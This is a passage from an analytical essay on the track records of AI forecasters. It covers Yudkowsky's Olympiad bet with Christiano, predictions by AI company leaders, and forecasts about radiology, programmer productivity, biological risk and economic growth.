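Jotto999 then promoted Garfinkel's post on Twitter, and Rob Bensinger, a defender of Yudkowsky, accused him of a double standard. Jotto999 had said that the informal predictions Yudkowsky cited as successes weren't a track record, but Garfinkel's examples of Yudkowsky's failures were just as informal. Bensinger also thought the strict definition of a track record left out most of what people know about each other's judgement. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling's discoveries and his poor arguments for huge doses of vitamin C are both evidence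 of how well he reasoned, though neither came with probabilities. Bensinger estimated that even a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks would provide only 1–10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on AGI to trust.

Jotto999 replied that if someone claims to be good at anticipating events, critics may point to things he said that look wrong, even if nobody can score them. That is fair, but Bensinger was right that critics should apply a consistent standard. If only scored predictions count, Yudkowsky has almost no track record, and Garfinkel's examples don't give him a bad one. If informal claims count too, his successes must be included along with his failures.

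Bensinger's 1–10% is harder to accept, because people can judge the same informal evidence so differently. Yudkowsky thought he had come out of the 2008 debate better than Hanson, while Garfinkel used the same debate as evidence against Yudkowsky.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky made one forecast that can be scored against another person's. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, and they looked for an event whose probability they disagreed about. They chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

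Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out a bet on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work within its time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky had at first spoken of AI having the ability "by end of 2025", but Christiano's terms excluded any AI built after the 2025 contest.

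Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had studied the question for long. Christiano's first estimate was 4% or less, and he raised it after looking through old problems and finding that four correct solutions out of six are sometimes enough for gold. Yudkowsky suspected that the methods for proving theorems had a lot of untapped potential. He gave his estimate of 16% after someone told him that the Metaculus forecast for a similar achievement was about 8%, and he described his estimate as doubling that forecast.

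AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its own system without entering, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). A commenter on Christiano's post says that he has confirmed the outcome. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, anyone who trusted the two views equally beforehand should now favour the one behind Yudkowsky's number by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano's view by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1.

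Yudkowsky gave the gold medal only a 16% chance, so he did not predict it. His squared error was about 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, and both would have done far better by answering 50%. Yudkowsky's forecast was still more accurate than Christiano's, and than those the domain experts and superforecasters made in 2022 on nearly the same question.

The difficulty of the exam also affected the outcome. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the Olympiad usually sets two hard problems but in 2025 set only one, which was exceptionally hard. Both systems solved the other five, just enough for gold, and failed on that one. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four years. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that, so this forecast doesn't help decide between them.

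### From a medal to human extinction

The ratio of 2 to 1 applies only to the views that produced the two numbers, and those may have been little more than hunches about mathematics contests. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the numbers reflected each man's general theory of AI. Otherwise they were hunches, and both theories really imply the same 12% chance of gold. The ratio between the theories is then

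$$\frac{0.25\times0.16+0.75\times0.12}{0.25\times0.08+0.75\times0.12}=\frac{0.13}{0.11}\approx1.2$$

One commenter on Christiano's post said he would shift by only about 1.05 to 1. Christiano agreed that telling people to double their trust in Yudkowsky would be unreasonable, because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

The result is evidence about how fast AI will advance. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. But extinction also depends on what advanced AI systems will aim for and whether people can control them, and an Olympiad doesn't test either. Two people could both have given the medal a 16% chance even if one thought extinction was nearly certain and the other put it at 5%.

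More bets of this kind would only slowly show who forecasts better. Even if 16% is right, the event doesn't happen 84% of the time, and each time it doesn't, the result slightly favours the person who said 8%. On average, it would take about 20 independent bets to produce 2 to 1 evidence in favour of the better forecaster. Christiano wanted a larger set of bets, but he and Yudkowsky struggled to find them. They looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a comparable risk, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

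### What long study can supply without a record

Garfinkel and Ngo disagreed less than they seemed to. Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but he denied that originality makes a person's probability estimates more reliable. Ngo cared more about which ideas deserve attention, and a scholar doesn't need a forecasting record for that purpose. A new concept or question can be useful even if the person who proposed it is badly calibrated, and others can check an argument without trusting its author.

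Readers can follow one of Yudkowsky's arguments from 2008, and Garfinkel's reply, without knowing who was right about anything else. Yudkowsky noted that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, which he gave as one reason to think that a small team could build a powerful AI with a few insights and little computing power. Garfinkel accepted that the size of the genome might limit how much code a human-level AI needs, perhaps to around 10 million lines. But a short program can still need an enormous amount of computing power, so the argument doesn't show that a small team could manage with little.

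Other researchers have examined Yudkowsky's arguments in this way, and have kept some and dropped others. According to Garfinkel, many who once expected AI's abilities to jump very suddenly no longer find the case for it compelling, though they still worry about the danger. Yudkowsky's near certainty of extinction is harder to check, because it also depends on how he weighs the arguments and how likely he thinks it is that they all miss something important. Readers who can't reconstruct those judgements would have to take them on trust, and his few scored forecasts give them little reason to do so.

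## Leaders of AI companies

The heads of AI companies can use new systems months before outside forecasters see them, and they decide what their companies build next. They also raise money, recruit staff and lobby governments partly by telling people what AI will soon do. A forecast from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk, who founded xAI, may therefore rest on better information than anyone else's and also serve to promote his company.

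### What leaders know and what they gain

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), held that March, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of its Claude model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its staff could therefore use a chatbot that outside forecasters couldn't try. But Amodei also said that developers can't be sure what a model can do until a million people are using it. Leaders with early access therefore know more about the next system than outsiders do, but less than one might assume.

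Outsiders have recently started to check leaders' claims about progress inside their companies. In late 2026 METR published a report from inside Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up AI research, and several forecasters moved their forecasts earlier in response. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked why they had needed three people from METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. His complaint suggests that the companies had been telling the truth, but it was still reasonable to discount their claims until someone without shares in the company had checked them.

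The financial stakes are large. In September 2026 Amodei said that AI progress had sharply accelerated and called for the industry to slow down. NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Zvi's *AI #195* reported that the company sold them in November. Zvi's *AI #191* reported that it had also been showing a draft AI bill around Congress.

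A forecast of rapid progress can help a company sell shares and persuade politicians that a bill it supports is urgent. But a call to slow down could reduce Anthropic's sales, so the company has conflicting interests, and readers can't correct for them simply by adding a few years to Amodei's forecasts.

### Predictions with a deadline

Several leaders have made predictions specific enough to check, at least roughly.

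| Leader and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", with a real effect on what companies produce | End of 2025 | Missed, but arguably true of one AI company by October 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
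| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models "may actually hit" its third safety level "this year" | End of 2025 | Anthropic applied that level's safeguards in May 2025 |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |

Altman made his prediction about agents in a blog post, *Reflections*, and VentureBeat (2025) quotes it alongside his forecast of AGI.

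Amodei's prediction about code became the best known of these, but in a version that went further than what he said. Fortune (2025) reported his prediction as AI writing 90% of all code produced, and said that it "could kill thousands of jobs". Amodei had said "the code" without making clear whose. In the same answer he said that programmers would still have to design the software and judge whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive as long as such tasks remained, though he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually. He also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months.

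Nobody counts all the code that people and machines write, so no one can say exactly when Fortune's version came true or will come true. A company can count its own code, but AI companies are probably the least typical.

The prediction about safety levels was more accurate. Anthropic grades its models by how dangerous they could be. The third level includes models that could let an unskilled person do work towards a biological weapon that would otherwise require a doctorate in virology. Two months after Amodei spoke, Anthropic applied the safeguards for this level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, without having established that the model was that dangerous. Amodei was also predicting a decision by his own company, probably about a model it was already developing. Outsiders can learn a lot from such a forecast, but it doesn't show much skill at predicting events he doesn't control.

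Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google but no longer led an AI company, had a clearer success. In July 2025 he predicted that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In September 2026 an OpenAI system produced what seems to be a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, though checking it fully could take years. By October AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems. In November Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems.

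### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of AI progress. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders expected too much, and only by a little. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that someone would have done "pretty well" by assuming that anything leaders predicted would happen in six months would take six to 18.

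Todd compares published forecasts of benchmark scores, the length of tasks AI can complete, revenue and mathematical discoveries with the latest figures. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. For his own forecasts on the panel, he also checks whether the result fell inside the range he gave.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
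|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Seems on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

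By his count, three of the five results fell within his ranges, and for the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. The LiveCodeBench Pro result he used is well above the 33% that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for GPT-5.2 at about the same time, but both figures exceed his forecast.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Progress that doubles a system's score from 2% to 4% would also double a score from 10% to 20%, but he had expected the second score to end up closer to 12%.

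He has a stake in finding that the heads of AI companies were nearly right, because that also defends an article he published in March 2025. He argued there that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the company heads' hype. But he also reports mistakes that he could have left out. For example, he had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

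His timing may exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated progress. Many of the forecasts are for the end of 2026, but he scored them in October. A benchmark score already above its forecast showed that the forecaster had expected too little progress, but a score still below its forecast had two more months to catch up, so none of these forecasts could yet be shown to be too high.

The groups also made their predictions in different ways. Panel members answered set questions about particular numbers, while leaders mostly make theirs in speeches, interviews and posts, where they choose the subject and often leave the terms vague. The comparison can show that leaders expected roughly the right pace, but it can't rank them against superforecasters as precisely as a tournament could.

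The rule of thumb is ambiguous for longer forecasts, because turning six months into 18 could mean adding a year or multiplying by three. In March 2025 Amodei expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in "two years, three years, maybe four years", with 70–80% confidence. Adding a year gives 2028 to 2030, while multiplying by three gives 2031 to 2037. Predictions about the next few months can't show which correction is right, and the choice matters most for the forecasts that governments care about.

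### How a miss can be a good forecast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives leaders a much worse record than Todd does. The website collects prominent predictions about AI and marks each one as a hit or a miss once its deadline has passed. By September 2026 it had marked five, and only one was a hit. The misses were the predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk in the table above and one about radiologists by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The hit was the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, which the site counts as a correct prediction by Yudkowsky even though he had given it only a 16% chance.

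Hit-or-miss scoring treats an event that comes a month late the same as one that never comes. For example, at the start of 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Altman's prediction about agents had failed. An OpenAI executive had described agents that would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms, but such agents had not changed most people's work. By October 2026, though, agents were doing so much at Anthropic that people were slowing them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude's work sessions came from agents waiting for a person's input.

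Suppose that counts as agents joining the workforce, and compare Altman with an imaginary sceptic who expected it at the end of 2030.

| Forecast | Right about 2025? | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: end of 2025 | No | At most 10 months too early |
| Sceptic: end of 2030 | Yes | At least 50 months too late |

The sceptic scores higher if forecasts are marked only as right or wrong, but Altman's date was far closer. A company deciding in January 2025 whether to prepare for agents would have done better to listen to Altman.

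This result depends on counting Anthropic, which makes the agents and has a strong incentive to use them. Altman wrote about "companies" in the plural, and about their output, which waiting times don't measure. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth. On a stricter reading, Altman's prediction still hasn't come true and his error is still growing.

Scoring by the size of the error is also flawed, because nobody can measure the error for an event that hasn't happened. An average of only the predictions that came true late leaves out the ones that never come true. Musk's prediction is hard to score because he didn't say how to test whether an AI is smarter than any human. Systems that can prove famous theorems, for example, may still write badly, as Zvi thinks today's do.

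Leaders could avoid most of these problems by giving probabilities, but they rarely do. Zvi, in *AI #194*, argues that forecasters should lose some credibility for a miss, but often only a little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will see half of all events happen later than their median date. The size of the loss should depend on the probability they gave. If Musk's "probably" meant 60%, his miss favours someone who had said 2% by 0.98 to 0.40, or about 2.5 to 1. If Altman's "may" meant 20%, his miss favours the same person by only about 1.2 to 1, though hit-or-miss scoring would penalise both men equally.

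### Skill or well-timed optimism

Leaders may have been roughly right because they understood the technology, or because they always expect fast progress and AI happened to advance quickly. Amodei describes a forecasting method that could count as skill. In a mid-2025 interview transcribed by Singju Post, he said that people misjudge exponential growth. If something doubles every six months, then two years before it reaches a target it is only a sixteenth of the way there, and most observers think the target is still far off.

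That reasoning held up well between 2025 and 2026, but it assumes only that the trend will continue, and anyone can assume that without seeing an unreleased system. To show that they know more, leaders would have to predict progress more accurately than the trend line does, for example by saying in advance when it will speed up or stall.

Amodei's record of predicting AI progress is mixed. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI had advanced about as he expected, within "a year or two", but that he might not have predicted how strongly it would advance in coding. In mid-2025 he called AI's weakness at more subjective tasks a temporary obstacle. More than a year later, the blogger Zvi still found AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. That is only one person's opinion, but it is consistent with Amodei being better at predicting the overall pace of progress than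 which abilities will come first.

Optimists also benefit from the timing of the scoring. Suppose three abilities arrive after one, two and eight years. An optimist predicted one year for each, while a more careful forecaster predicted 1.5, 3 and 6 years.

| When someone scores them | Optimist's average error | Careful forecaster's average error |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 years, counting the two that have arrived | 0.5 years | 0.75 years |
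| After 8 years, counting all three | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |

The optimist leads early on only because the ability she was most wrong about hasn't arrived yet. Todd's comparison covers a year and a half, so it could favour leaders for the same reason. Opinion can also turn against leaders. 80,000 Hours recounts that by late 2025 many people had concluded that industry insiders had been too hopeful, because systems trained to reason about mathematics and code were not improving as much at messier tasks. Less than a year later, Todd called the same leaders only slightly optimistic.

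Self-driving has progressed more slowly, so forecasts about it are a better test of whether someone is merely an optimist. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and none did. This is a reason to trust Musk's dates less, since he was much too early about one kind of AI before he made his prediction about another. It is little evidence about Amodei, who was not making those forecasts.

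Leaders can also be judged by their predictions about how AI will change the world. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that the industry was right about how quickly AI would improve, but asks where the promised growth and job losses are. Leaders have the most inside knowledge of what their systems can do, but know much less about how quickly a hospital or a bank will change the way it works. Their accuracy about AI's capabilities is therefore only weak support for their forecasts of how quickly organizations will change.

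AI companies could easily produce better evidence of their leaders' forecasting skill. Each January, leaders could write down probabilities for fifty specific results, including some that they expect AI not to achieve, and give the list to an outside body to score a year later. They would have shown skill if their probabilities were more accurate than both an extrapolation of the trend and the predictions of forecasters without inside access. Giving every result a high probability would lower their score whenever a result didn't happen.

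## Forecasts of AI's effects on work, the economy and biosecurity

Someone who correctly predicts what an AI system will be able to do may still have little idea what effects it will have. Suppose a system can help with half of the work in an office. If 40% of the staff use it and it saves them a quarter of their time on that work, the office saves 5% of its working hours (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). If everyone uses it and it saves them four-fifths of the time, the office saves 40%. The same system could produce either result, depending on how many people use it and how long they spend checking its output.

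AI's effect on a job also depends on cost, regulation, insurance, the parts of the job that the system can't do, and how much more of a service people buy once it gets cheaper. AI researchers don't usually study these factors. Economists, managers and the people who do the job know more about them, though they may not be better at forecasting.

### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now." *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that he said it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists, the doctors who specialise in medical imaging, within five years. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* recalls him adding that it might take ten, which most retellings leave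 out. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, writes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that the two other AI researchers on stage did not object and that he found the argument compelling himself.

Hinton was partly right about what AI would be able to do. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of these models look for one problem in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

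Good results in trials had already misled people about an earlier generation of software. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists who used computer aids to read mammograms did better than those who worked alone. Regulators approved the aids in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used them for about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Doctors seem to have relied on it too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used a computer aid found barely half of the cancers, while those who read the same films without it found 68%.

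Even an accurate model faces other obstacles. American regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, each scan would take 64% as much of a radiologist's time as before. Hospitals could keep every radiologist busy if the number of scans rose by about 56% (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Such a rise is plausible. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists got through scans much faster, and the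 use of imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. However, one reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so 36% may be too low for them.

The number of radiologists has grown since Hinton spoke. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the number enrolled in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme, rose 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. An economist told Fortune (2026) that the increase was about 10% over ten years and that there was a huge shortage. The radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, has grown by 55% since 2016. Radiologists' average income was $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would be worse.

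Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together in a few years. This is a fair correction of his forecast about the technology, but it doesn't justify his advice about training. Gans thinks Hinton was qualified to predict whether AI could read scans, but that the case for closing training programmes also depended on many things outside his expertise. The radiologist John Mongan similarly says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the people making these predictions understood computer vision but "didn't really understand radiology".

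People who had studied the job in detail made better forecasts. Gans and his co-authors discussed Hinton's claim in a book and listed five roles that humans would keep in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term, such as choosing the image and overriding the machine. They did not say that radiologists would necessarily fill those roles, so their forecast was cautious and did not predict growth. The head of radiology at the Mayo Clinic told Lohr that his department had not expected AI to replace radiologists, though he was recalling this nine years later.

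Gans also thinks that if AI has not displaced people from a job that looked so exposed, we should be more confident that it won't displace them elsewhere. But radiologists have protection from the law and the insurance market that most programmers and clerks lack. Some managers think radiologists owe their jobs to this protection. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", though the article disputes this.

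### The programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025 METR tested whether AI tools helped experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 people who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one.

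The study measured the percentage change in the time a task took:

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1$$

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result. These forecasters received detailed information about the study and earned more for accurate answers.

| Who | Estimated change in time | Distance from the result |
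|---|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% | 58 points |
| Machine learning specialists, in advance | −38% | 57 points |
| The programmers, in advance | −24% | 43 points |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% | 39 points |
| A baseline of "no effect" | 0% | 19 points |
| Measured result | +19% | |

AI made the programmers slower. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time was 2% to 39%, so even if the true increase was only 2%, the economists' and machine learning specialists' forecasts would have been about 40 percentage points too optimistic.

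The specialists had some grounds for optimism. Two earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for programming tasks by 21% and 56%. But the task in the second experiment was to write a very basic web server, and similar code had probably appeared many times in the AI's training data. The programmers in METR's study worked on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and they had a deep knowledge of these projects that the AI lacked. They accepted less than 44% of the code that AI generated, and most said they had to make major changes to it. The specialists seem to have applied a result from simple tasks to a much harder setting, as Hinton had done with scans.

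The programmers' own mistake illustrates fractionated expertise. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were informative, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, both before and after doing the work. They had learned over years how long programming tasks take, but they had never seen the same task done both with and without AI.

This was still a single trial with 16 programmers. All 88 outside forecasts concerned the same result, so together they test the forecasters' judgement only once. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time.

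Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced the time tasks took by 18% among 10 programmers from the first study and by 4% among 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks from the study to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruiting harder.

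The tools' effect has therefore probably moved closer to what the specialists predicted, but nobody knows how far. The interval for the returning programmers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, which puts the specialists' original forecast at its edge. That forecast may have been early rather than wrong in principle. But the specialists were asked about the tools of early 2025, and anyone who had planned a software budget around their answer would have lost money.

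Asking people how much AI helps them may not be a reliable way to fill the gap. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered that programmers in the first trial had thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

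### A biological danger placed in the future

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk contains an error in the opposite direction. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put that risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

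The specialists and superforecasters typically thought AI was still years away from this level of skill. Tests of an OpenAI model in 2025 suggested that the model had already reached it.

Biologists know more than AI researchers about growing viruses, but that knowledge does not help them predict a language model's score. The superforecasters did not predict AI performance well either, here or in the institute's 2022 tournament.

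The specialists gave the 1.5% figure when they thought the skill was far off, so it can't simply be taken as the current annual risk. Someone who learns that AI has already passed the test might decide that the danger is greater than they thought, or that the test is a worse guide to danger than they had assumed. Answering questions about an experiment is also different from carrying one out. The specialists thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, together with better safeguards on AI models, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

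Events will be slow to show whether these probabilities are any good. If ten years pass without such an epidemic, the evidence will favour someone who said 0.3% a year over someone who said 1.5% by

$$\left(\frac{0.997}{0.985}\right)^{10}\approx 1.13$$

to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. The specialists' forecast of AI's abilities was wrong within months, while their forecast of its effects may never get a fair test.

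### What economists expect from rapid progress

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the largest study of this kind, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast AI progress and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, much longer than most surveys about AI.

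Participants first forecast how they expected the American economy to develop, then forecast it again under three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and writes books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

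| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29, as expected | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, as expected | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups forecast almost the same growth for the next few years, close to the recent average of 2.4%. The economists expected that even rapid AI progress would produce growth no faster than America had after the Second World War. They also expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults who work or are looking for work from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of that drop, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that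 earlier technologies such as electricity had taken decades to spread through the economy.

People might disagree about the economy because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that the first reason was the main one. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about AI progress.

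The economists' answers show how the second kind of disagreement could be so small. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point gap in its probability changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts differed more when they all assumed rapid progress. The middle half of those forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, compared with 2% to 3% when they made no assumption about AI.

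This result depends on who took part. Some writers think very advanced AI could raise growth to around 30% a year. Among people who believed that, the same 13-point gap would change expected growth by more than 3.5 points, and Cunningham might well be right about them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who assume the rapid scenario may picture different systems, in which case some of their disagreement about economics is really about AI.

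Only about 3% of the economists and AI specialists invited to take the survey completed it, and the economists who did were younger and less often cited than those invited. Just two of the 69 came from the list of especially well-known economists. The survey also displayed past economic data prominently, which may have drawn people's forecasts towards it.

Almost none of these forecasts has resolved, because the main questions are about 2030 and 2050. Even the first results may be weak evidence about who was right. Most official and private forecasters expect growth of about 2% a year for 2025–29, compared with the economists' 2.5%. If both forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly the spread of the economists' combined forecasts, then growth of exactly 2.5% would favour the economists by only about 1.06 to 1. If growth is unusually fast, people will also argue about how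 much of it AI caused.

The economists' forecast of AI use may give an earlier indication of their accuracy. They expected people to use generative AI for 10.1% of working hours in 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024. A similar measure in Benjamin Todd's comparison had already reached 5.7% by the end of 2025. If use keeps growing by the same amount each year, it will pass 10% around the end of 2027, so the economists may have underestimated adoption. They could still be right about economic growth, because people can use a tool for many hours without producing much more.

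### Errors in both directions

Hinton overestimated how much AI would change radiology, and both economists and machine learning specialists overestimated how much it would help programmers. The biological specialists underestimated AI, as did the forecasters who predicted that the leading AI companies would earn about half of what they did in 2025. A reader therefore can't correct forecasts of AI's effects by always adjusting them in the same direction.

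The errors follow a rough pattern. Forecasts were too high when AI had to fit into work that skilled people already did well, and too low when they concerned AI's test scores or sales. But these are only four cases, and people remember them partly because the forecasts were so wrong. If a hospital manager correctly predicted in 2016 that little would change for radiologists, newspapers probably didn't report it.

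Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think that technical knowledge cannot settle how AI will affect society. They divide people into "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. In their view, the two camps mainly disagree about whether intelligence is possible without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. The last question is about history, so someone can know exactly how a language model works without having special insight into it. Fisher and Severini conclude that debates about AI's future need a wider idea of who counts as an expert. For example, they object that the head of the United Nations treated a 2023 warning about extinction as the shared verdict of AI experts, who were deeply divided.

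The economists' survey supports part of this argument, because participants disagreed widely about the effects even when told to assume the same AI. Radiology supports it too, since the people who had studied the job were more cautious than the computer scientist. The programming trial gives weaker support, because the people who knew the work best were closer to the truth than the outside specialists but were still wrong about whether AI would help at all.

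Bringing in more disciplines would make forecasters less likely to overlook something important, such as malpractice insurance, but it would not by itself provide forecasting skill. Historians, sociologists and philosophers who join the debate are scholars, like the AI researchers already in it, and have even fewer scored predictions about AI. Fisher and Severini themselves give a cautionary example, the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he noticed that coal production doubled at regular intervals, and he extended the pattern to technology in general and later to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity".

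## AI systems as forecasters

AI researchers have professional standing but few scored forecasts. An AI system has no degree or post, but it can answer more forecasting questions in four months than most researchers answer in a career. In the first four months of 2026, 173 of these systems, or "bots", entered a Metaculus tournament with 297 scored questions.

### From a question to a probability

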